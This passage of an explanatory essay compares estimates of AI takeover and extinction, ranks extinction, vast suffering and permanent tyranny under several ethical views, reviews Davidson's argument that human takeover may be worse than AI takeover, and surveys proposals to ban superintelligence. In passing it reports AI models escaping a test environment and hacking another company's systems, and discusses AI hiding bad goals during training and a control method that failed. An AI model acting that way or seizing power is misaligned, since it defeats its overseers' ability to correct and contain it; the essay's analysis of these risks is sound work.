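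People easily lose these distinctions when they collect estimates. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, which gives Paul Christiano's estimate as 50%. But in 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. His closest figure to 50% is a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years, which includes futures where nobody dies early.

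Different time horizons also make estimates hard to compare. Hubinger's figure can't simply be extended to the rest of the century. A 10% risk that recurred every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but the risk he describes presumably depends on superintelligence arriving, and if people got through that safely, later decades might be much less dangerous.

Estimates of a risk can depend heavily on whether people are expected to try to prevent it. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. A low estimate may therefore depend on governments and companies taking action. One reader of Hanania's article made this point about optimistic forecasts in general, some of which may depend on governments banning or restricting the technology. Citing such a forecast as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

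To get a single number from the institute's two scenarios, a reader has to decide how likely each one is. Assuming progress is either rapid or slow, with nothing in between, the chance of AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 is 6% if the two are equally likely and 9.2% if rapid progress is 90% likely.

### From takeover to extinction

To turn a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction, you have to say how often takeover kills everyone and how often extinction happens without it:

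P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction if no takeover)

Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's notes, in which Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. Multiplying the two gives 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that AI leads to extinction if it doesn't take over, perhaps because somebody uses it to make a weapon. That adds 0.65 × 0.01, or 0.65%, for a total of about 9.4%.

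Greenblatt's 9.4% is close to Hubinger's "greater than 10%", but the two figures cover different periods. Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, so most of the 9.4% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and extinction follows at some point.

The result depends heavily on the 25% chance that a takeover leads to extinction. John-Clark Levin's estimates imply about a 78% chance that nearly everyone would die after a takeover, which would raise the first part of the sum from 8.75% to 27%. If takeover always meant extinction, that part would be 35%.

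### Ball and Tegmark

When Dean Ball and Max Tegmark debated a ban in November 2025, the host asked each for his p(doom). Ball said 0.01% "or something like that" and Tegmark said over 90%, but the transcript published by The Cognitive Revolution shows that they were answering different questions.

The host asked Ball to imagine ten years without additional regulation and suggested that doom might mean half of humanity dying. Ball's answer was about AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark gave the chance that "we lose control" if companies can legally launch superintelligence without first showing it is safe. He did not say how many people would die, and he did not expect things to go that way. He called himself "quite optimistic" because he thinks China and the United States will both stop anyone from building something they can't control.

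Comparing the two figures requires multiplying Tegmark's 90% by the chance that somebody launches a superintelligence within ten years and by the chance that losing control of it kills large numbers of people. If each of these is 50%, purely for illustration, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. This is still 2,250 times Ball's figure, so on these guesses the difference in wording explains only a factor of four.

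The rest is mostly real disagreement. Ball doubts that any leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government, and thinks the company would probably call the authorities instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it if they had known what it did. Ball also argued that people have always used general-purpose technologies to improve those same technologies, such as iron tools to make better iron, without the improvement ever accelerating out of control. Tegmark thinks it never did because humans were always involved and slowed it down.

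Tegmark also cited a study he had done with three graduate students in which, by his account, a popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result is a good reason to distrust the method, but 92% is not the probability that humanity loses control, because developers could use a different method or decide not to go ahead.

Ball's number deserves even less weight. He later wrote on Twitter that he had made it up on the spot because he considers p(doom) unserious. He also said "sub 1%" during the debate, and his answer probably shouldn't be read as more precise than that. The illustrative 22.5% is still more than 20 times as high as 1%.

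His p(doom) also makes him sound more optimistic than he is. Later in the debate he said it seemed "very likely" to him that a small, barely legitimate group would control the technology and a large underclass would have almost no power. That future resembles authoritarian capture, though he did not say it would be permanent.

### How good are the forecasters?

Forecasters have repeatedly brought forward their predictions about AI progress. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2042 figure was already more than 18 months old when it came out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that AI able to match an AI company's researchers would arrive in 2027.

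Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which a panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' forecast for December.

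Faster progress is a reason to raise estimates that cover short periods, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive within them. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Someone could badly underestimate the speed of AI research and still be right that companies will keep the results under control. However, the institute's optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that rapid progress adds to the danger by leaving society less time to adapt.

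Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly quickly. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, and people with good records on other questions disagree about AI. Thirteen forecasters from the group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Even allowing for the difference between takeover and extinction, they were much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters.

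Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in that survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, which added the word "unimpeded". But many AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), so their skill at building AI may not make them good judges of whether it will escape control.

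Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably agree so closely because they learned the answer from what people have written, including the published surveys, so Kauk does not treat their answers as independent judgements.

Another approach is to start from historical cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked at how often comparable events, such as threatening inventions, defective products and the arrival of humans among large animals, had ended badly. Depending on the comparison, he estimated between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 6 chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate rises as more weight is given to what humans did to other species. His estimates of how far AI would take control of humanity's resources were much higher,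 from 5% to 60%. The historical cases can't settle which comparison is right, but they do support treating takeover and extinction as separate outcomes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these figures comes from a validated method. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and they think people should treat p(doom) the same way. They are right that a 10% estimate from a survey is far less well founded than one from an insurer with decades of claims data. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how seriously to take the danger, and even a decision to do nothing relies on a guess about how large it is.

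### The shortage of estimates for suffering and capture

Nearly all of these figures concern extinction, takeover or mass death. The few published views on the probability of s-risks are not based on any calculation. For lasting totalitarian rule, the main estimates are guesses by two people: Stephen Clare's 0.3% over about a century and Bryan Caplan's 5% over a thousand years.

It is much easier to survey people about extinction than about suffering in digital minds, because everyone knows what it means for all humans to be dead. Saeri and colleagues did ask experts about the welfare of AI systems, but their severity scale covered only other kinds of harm, so they told the experts to adapt its column on human and civil rights. Several experts found this so confusing that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, and the researchers left the results out of their main comparison.

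People who treat a missing estimate as zero will underrate suffering and capture. Comparing the available estimates can also mislead. The AI authors' 10% is more than 30 times Clare's 0.3%, but this doesn't show that extinction is 30 times as likely as capture, because the 10% also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, while Clare counts only permanent dominance over all rivals. Some of the AI authors may even have counted a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment, so adding the two figures could count the same outcome twice.

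The gap nearly disappears when experts rate both dangers on the same scale in the same study. Those surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% from the centralisation of power and about 17% from misaligned AI. With affordable safeguards, their estimates fell to 11% and 9%. This is the best direct comparison available, but 18% is not the probability of a permanent dictatorship, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and the bar for catastrophe is low.

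The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closer to measuring an early stage of capture. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of these democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, though, and the panel was not asked whether these would.

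People in the field seem to know that capture has had too little attention. Of the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, 43 wanted more effort spent on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, but the survey had no question about how likely such a seizure was. The table also has no estimate of the chance that a ban on superintelligence would itself end in tyranny.

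## Which outcome would be worst?

Vast suffering is the worst of the three outcomes on most ethical views, if it outweighs the good in the same future. Extinction and authoritarian capture are harder to rank, because the order depends on how bad life under the regime would be, whether the regime could ever fall, and how much it matters if future generations never exist.

### What makes an outcome severe

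| | Extinction | Vast suffering | Permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many it harms | About 8 billion people | Up to 10^25 minds at a time around one star, on one estimate | Everyone the regime rules, in every generation |
| How badly | Death, with or without suffering beforehand | Severe suffering | Anything from lost freedom to torture |
| For how long | Suffering ends with the last person | As long as somebody runs the minds | As long as the regime survives |
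| Chance of recovery | None | Some, if anyone with enough power wants to stop it | Some, unless lock-in is complete |
| Future lost | Everything people and their descendants would have done | Perhaps very little, if most other minds are happy | Freedom, and whatever else the regime suppresses |

How people die affects how bad extinction would be. A superintelligence might kill everyone instantly and without warning, or it might take months, while people watched their families die and knew that nobody would survive. After an ordinary disaster, people comfort one another with the thought that life will go on. The last humans would not have that comfort, so their final months might be worse than those of victims of a catastrophe that killed nearly as many people.

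Extinction would prevent far more lives than it would end. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, assuming a constant population and 100-year lives. That is about 60,000 for each person alive now. Extinction would also end science, music and friendship, which many people value for more than the happiness they bring. Some of these would survive under a tyranny, though perhaps only in forms the ruler approved of.

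A tyranny might harm each person less than death would, but it would have new victims in every generation. If it ruled eight billion people at a time and each lived for 80 years, it would rule about 100 billion people over a thousand years.

### Four ethical views

| Ethical view | Usual order, worst first | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Vast suffering, extinction, tyranny | Tyranny is worse than extinction if its subjects' lives are bad on the whole |
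| Person-affecting | Vast suffering, extinction, tyranny | Vast suffering may not count at all if the victims would not otherwise have existed |
| Suffering-focused | Vast suffering, tyranny, extinction | Extinction is worse if the AI then creates suffering minds |
| Rights-based | Vast suffering, then either of the others | The order depends on which rights matter most and whether digital minds have any |

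Total utilitarians prefer the future with the most happiness, minus suffering, summed over everyone who ever lives. Most of them think extinction would be bad mainly because future generations would never exist, rather than because billions of people would die. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that even a universal and voluntary refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

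For a total utilitarian, tyranny is better than extinction as long as the lives under it contain more good than bad. It can even be better than freedom if its population is large enough. Ten trillion subjects whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 point of wellbeing each, have a total of 10 trillion points, while 10 billion free people at 80 points each have a total of 800 billion. Many people take such results as a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

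Total utilitarians don't always rank an s-risk as the worst outcome either. They would far prefer a future with vast suffering to extinction if nearly everyone else in it were happy. They would also count any experiences the AI itself had, and those of any minds it created. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, total utilitarians would still see value in that future.

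On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people who die. Jan Narveson, a philosopher who held such a view, saw nothing bad about humanity dying out if everyone freely chose not to have children. But he would presumably have objected strongly to an AI killing eight billion people.

Someone with this view would compare extinction with tyranny by looking at the people alive when the takeover happens. They would either die or be oppressed, and most would probably rather live. Later generations exist only if humanity survives, so their happiness would not count in the regime's favour.

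A strict person-affecting view implies that if a superintelligence creates minds that suffer, their agony does not count, because they would not otherwise have existed. Few people can accept this, so defenders usually treat creating a miserable life as bad while denying that creating a happy one is good. Vast suffering then becomes the worst outcome, and a tyranny with enough miserable subjects could be worse than extinction.

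People with suffering-focused views care more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. They usually consider tyranny worse than extinction, because tyranny would prolong the human suffering that extinction would end. The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that it would be better if no people existed. But he opposes killing anyone to bring this about, as do nearly all who share his conclusion. Extinction by AI might not reduce suffering much, because the AI could create minds that suffer, and any surviving wild animals would still starve and be eaten.

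People with rights-based views hold that everyone has rights, such as the right not to be killed, that nobody may override just to make others better off. They use these rights mainly to judge actions, so they may refuse to rank outcomes at all. A runaway AI may not be the kind of thing that can violate a right, in which case the wrong would lie with the developers who endangered everyone without asking.

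Someone who does rank the outcomes by rights could consider extinction worse than tyranny, because people must be alive to enjoy any other right. But counting violations could make tyranny worse, because extinction would have eight billion victims, while the regime described above would have 100 billion over a thousand years. If digital minds have rights, vast suffering would involve far more violations than either.

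### Would life under a permanent tyranny be worth living?

People under a locked-in regime would not necessarily be miserable. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a future that people want even though it permanently rules out something much better. At the other extreme, a regime could keep everyone alive in order to punish them.

Most people who have lived under totalitarian governments tried to stay alive. This suggests that they preferred life to death, but it is weak evidence that their lives were good, because people also stay alive out of fear of dying, care for their families and hope that things will improve. If they knew a regime was permanent, they would lose that hope. A life can also be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, and total utilitarians comparing tyranny with an empty world need to know whether lives are worth starting.

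Looking only at the typical subject can also mislead. Suppose nine people in ten have tolerable lives, worth 10 points each, and the regime tortures the tenth, whose life is worth −100. The average is 9 − 10, or −1. Total utilitarians would then consider the regime slightly worse than extinction, even though 90% of its subjects are glad to be alive. Someone who gave extra weight to the worst-off would reach the same conclusion even if the regime tortured fewer people.

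A ruler with obedient AI would not need healthy workers, but would be rich enough to make everyone comfortable at almost no cost. How well people lived would then depend mostly on what the ruler was like.

### A tyranny that might end

The philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner Bertrand Russell argued about tyranny and extinction with the philosopher Sidney Hook during the Cold War. According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Soviet world rule would be so dreadful that he would prefer human extinction. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that if people survived, life might become far better than it had ever been. As an example, he said that Genghis Khan was terrible but Kublai Khan, who ruled about a generation later, was admirable. He admitted that Hook could have found counter-examples. In a passage collected in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell also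 recalls his horror at hearing Eleanor Roosevelt express the same preference in a BBC discussion.

According to the Cold War essay *Quick and the Dead*, Russell's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament thought the West should risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union to avoid annihilation. Hook (1962) argued that the dominance might not be temporary. When people resisted the Nazis, there were still free countries and other countries hostile to Hitler. But a communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that didn't hand over its resistance fighters.

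The Soviet Union's collapse within three decades seems to favour Russell, but it doesn't refute Hook, because the Soviet Union never ruled the world and always had powerful rivals. A world regime backed by superintelligence would be closer to the case Hook feared than any government so far.

If a regime eventually falls, total utilitarians should usually consider it much less bad than extinction. A tyranny that lasted 1,000 years would take up only 0.01% of the 10 million years in Sagan's calculation. Even a regime with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

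Even a fairly small chance of overthrow could make a bad regime preferable to extinction. Suppose again that a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If a lasting regime is worth −5 and an early overthrow restores the full 100, the regime is better than extinction when the chance of early overthrow is above about 5%. If a lasting regime is worth −50, the chance has to be above one in three.

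A revolution centuries after the takeover would be little comfort to the people who were alive when the regime took power. On a person-affecting view, such a late recovery also does little to make the regime preferable to extinction, because the people who would enjoy it would not exist if humanity had died out.

The public was divided too. When Gallup asked Britons during a crisis over Berlin whether they would rather be "Red than dead", 31% chose Red, 21% preferred nuclear war and 48% refused to answer, Time magazine reported. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war. *Better Dead Than Red*, a history page on American civil defence, cites a 1961 poll in which 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism.

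Americans may have been more hostile to communism or more confident of surviving, or the pollsters may have worded their questions differently. Neither poll asked about human extinction, and someone might be willing to die to keep their country free but not to end humanity for that.

### What experiments have found

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to disagree with him, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future.

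Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Of the British participants who gave that ranking, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dead and 100% dead was greater than the difference between nobody dead and 80% dead.

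The researchers gave other participants different versions of the scenario, and their answers changed a great deal:

| Version | British participants who thought the last 20% was the bigger step | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe makes people sterile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| A catastrophe kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
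| A catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually concentrate on the immediate deaths and forget the future. The results for zebras and sterility fit this, since people presumably feel less horror at the immediate harm and can pay more attention to what comes later. In the American sample, though, the result for sterility could easily be due to chance.

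The utopia result is the most relevant to tyranny because it shows that people care how good the survivors' future would be. Participants might well have found the last 20% of deaths less important if the survivors faced a permanent dictatorship, but this is a guess, because none of the versions in the table included a bad future.

People who work on these risks judge extinction differently from the public. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 thought losing the last 20% of humanity would be worse than losing the first 80%, without being reminded of the future or told it would be utopian. When they tell the public that extinction is uniquely bad, they are relying on a judgement that most people don't share until someone draws their attention to the future.

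In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in their American and Chinese surveys thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The Americans' strongest reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. Two of these reasons go beyond the immediate harm, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people neglect the future. Both findings make sense if people care about the future when a survey lists it as a reason but rarely think of it unprompted.

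People's sense of how bad extinction would be also depends on what they have just been thinking about. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. Answering the city question first did not, however, make people more willing to spend money on preventing extinction instead of healthcare or education.

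Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing extinction with tyranny in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they asked about 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters to rate the impact of 18 possible results of AI on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". These included extinction and a "dystopia" in which AI takes over from the world's governments and rules in a way most people find unacceptable, perhaps with constant surveillance, extreme poverty or a ban on religion.

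Both groups rated dystopia, extinction and the collapse of civilisation, taken together, as less likely than most of the other risks but more harmful. People who gave dystopia a high rating for harm tended to rate the other two highly as well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.81), but these correlations don't show which of the three they considered worst. The scale also stopped at "catastrophic", so anyone who gave both extinction and dystopia the maximum could not indicate that one was far worse. An AI rules the dystopia, so the ratings may not apply to a human dictatorship.

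### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that it would be worse for a human to take over the world than for an AI to do so, although people often assume the opposite. He presents his argument as a rough note and is not confident in it.

Davidson first compares the average values of humans and AI. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from such selfishness. Developers train AI to be helpful, honest and kind, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than any society watches its citizens. Davidson thinks today's models are already nicer than most people. He expects this advantage to shrink, because more training will take place in automated environments that reward AI for finishing tasks. AI trained mainly in this way might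 spend much of the future on projects of no value to anyone.

The average human and the average AI matter less than the ones that would actually seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 humans and 100 AIs, and score each by how good the future would be under its absolute rule:

- Ninety of the humans are decent and would produce a future worth 60. The other ten are cruel and would produce one worth −20.
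- Ninety of the AIs are kind and would produce a future worth 80. The other ten have alien goals and would produce one worth 0.

Now suppose that eight of the ten cruel humans and eight of the ten alien AIs would seize power if they could. Twelve of the decent humans would too, perhaps because they think they know best. Only two of the kind AIs would, because training has given the rest a strong aversion to seizing power.

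| Who rules | Average value of the future |
|---|---|
| An AI chosen at random | 72 |
| A human chosen at random | 52 |
| An AI that seizes power (2 kind, 8 alien) | 16 |
| A human who seizes power (12 decent, 8 cruel) | 28 |
| A human who seizes power, if only 2 decent people would do it | −4 |

The AIs are better on average, but among those that seize power, the humans are better. If decent people are less willing to seize power, as in the last row, the AIs that seize power are better than the humans who do. The averages are therefore not enough to compare those who would seize power, and nobody has good figures for the other factors.

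Davidson gives reasons to think that selection would affect AIs less than this example suggests. If an AI takes over, its developers failed to make it obedient, but they may still have made it kind. If half of the kind AIs and half of the alien ones would seize power, the average among those that do stays at 72. He also doubts that AI will end up with truly alien goals, because he thinks humans and AI naturally pick up the same broad concepts.

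Davidson expects the kind of person who takes over the world to be self-obsessed, and probably narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person might act out of sadism or revenge, motives he considers less likely in an AI. But people often treat others badly to get something they want, and someone who already had everything would have less reason to.

Davidson also thinks a human would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, for example by mishandling threats from other powerful agents or allowing the spread of a technology that could destroy civilisation. In the first version of the note, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, he adds that competence in a leader often matters more than good values. This gives AI less of an advantage than it seems to, because a human ruler could take a superintelligence's advice, as he acknowledges, and competence makes things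 worse if the AI's goals are bad.

### Replies to Davidson

After a long discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought human takeover would probably be better on average, but was very uncertain.

Several readers doubted that we can infer much about a superintelligence's values from today's models, since good behaviour in training can hide bad goals. One reader cited experiments in which the language model GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37% for humans. Other models cooperated much less in similar experiments. The same reader pointed out that the models had nothing to gain or lose.

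A reader posting as evhub argued that Davidson is right only if alignment turns out to be easy. Alignment might be easy if developers mostly trained AI to predict text and then refined it with a little human feedback, but training AI to achieve results is likely to make alignment much harder. In that case, an AI takeover would be the usual result of companies building something powerful whose goals they never controlled, rather than a rare failure by a mostly kind system.

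Another reader pointed to AI systems that had already learned the wrong goals. One was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could eventually work out what that system was doing, but they might not be able to do so with a far more complicated one. This is a good reply to Davidson's claim that AI will care about things humans recognise.

The same reader thought AI takeover much more likely than human takeover to cause extinction, since hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. Even a cruel ruler usually wants other people around to love, admire or fear him. Someone objected that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that with superintelligence a ruler like Hitler might kill nearly everyone and replace them with AI companions that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. The first reader answered that even then the survivors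 might one day build something better. A human with absolute power could cause extinction, but an AI with the wrong goals could cause it as a side effect, so it would be wrong to treat the two risks as equal.

Human rule may also be easier to recover from than AI rule. A human ruler can die, change his mind or be influenced by people he cares about. One reply is that the ruler would ask a superintelligence how to entrench his power, and might become immortal. This reply is strong if the AI works as well as the ruler hopes. But a regime that depends on one human still has a point of failure that an AI's rule would lack.

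One reader suggested that a dictator's cruelty would mostly affect the people near him. Few power-hungry people have strong feelings about what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well. Another reader disagreed because many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live. A ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible might also send out machines to collect all the matter and energy within reach, leaving nothing for anyone else.

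Whether human or AI rule would be worse also depends on how people get control of the AI. If companies fail to protect their most powerful models, the people who steal them will be those able and willing to break into a large company or a government. One reader thought that typical rule by such people would be worse than typical AI rule. If security is good, the people in control are likely to be less frightening, which makes human rule more favourable relative to AI rule.

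Davidson's argument is strongest on deliberate cruelty. One reader listed motives that lead people to hurt each other, including revenge, envy, religious dogma and the wish to preserve a hierarchy, and noted that an AI would probably have few of them. But an AI could cause vast suffering as a by-product of its work, and the experiments with insecure code show that training can produce malice by accident. Someone who cares most about preventing torture has more reason to agree with Davidson than someone who cares most about human survival, because human rule carries a greater risk of cruelty, while extinction is more likely under AI rule.

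## What would a regime to prevent superintelligence do?

To prevent superintelligence, a government could require a licence for building powerful AI, give itself the means to switch AI off, or ban superintelligence. Governments could also sign a treaty that lets them inspect and, as a last resort, attack one another's data centres. The table lists these designs in order of the power they require, although real proposals often combine them.

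| Design | What it watches | Whom it can coerce | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Companies that train or release large models | Developers in one country | Until the legislature repeals it |
| Off switch | Data centres and the AI running in them | Data centre operators and developers in one country | The power is permanent, but each shutdown is temporary |
| National ban | Computing and research that could lead to superintelligence | Anyone in one country | Until the legislature repeals it |
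| Treaty with inspection and enforcement | Chips, chip factories, training runs and researchers around the world | Companies, individuals and governments, including governments that never signed | Until its members agree that building superintelligence is safe, perhaps for decades |

### Licensing

Neither Britain nor the United States makes companies get permission before they release a model. British regulators have no power to test a model before its release or block it, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The heads of the leading companies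 signed an accord with Donald Trump in September 2026, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes it as voluntary.

A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, comes close to licensing. It would make the Department of Energy review any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and fine developers who didn't comply at least $1 million a day. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into training.

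Licensing can prevent a disaster only if the tests reveal the danger. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A regulator who took this seriously might refuse every application for such a system, which would amount to a ban, while a more lenient one might approve a dangerous model in good faith.

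### An off switch

In 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would give them as much notice as possible so they could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, they would have to fix the problem and monitor for new ones before restarting. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

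An off switch interferes little with ordinary business, but it helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the AI is still on computers the government controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In a similar attack, a British switch could shut down machines in Britain but not servers abroad. A government also cannot use a switch to halt the development of superintelligence unless it knows which data centres are doing the work.

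### National bans

Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the human authorities. Nobody can safely build such a system to see whether it qualifies, so the ban would depend on separate powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that could help to create one. The bill's reach would depend largely on what the government counted as a precursor.

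Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

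The American bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause and a permit system. The pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or release any not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who tried to end the pause by refusing to staff the department would only prolong it.

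After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. They would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

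The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already narrowed its definition of superintelligence. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. In the version they introduced on 23 and 24 September, this part of the definition covers only AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Critics still consider it too broad.

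The bill's prospects have improved since the midterm elections, but not enough to overcome a likely veto. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

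### Who would run a treaty?

The draft agreement Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is far more detailed than any of these bills. It aims to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, because they lead in AI and no treaty could work without them. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council would appoint for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council would need consensus to adopt anything, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

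Other countries could object but would not make the decisions. A country that suspected another of cheating could file a complaint, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complaint would go to the Council. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or change the limits on their work.

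### Limits on computing, chips and research

The treaty would regulate AI training by the number of operations it uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers hand over their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Ban, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars |
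| Above 10^23, to modify a model that already exists | Ban |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another of that size without an exemption. The treaty would treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developer intended.

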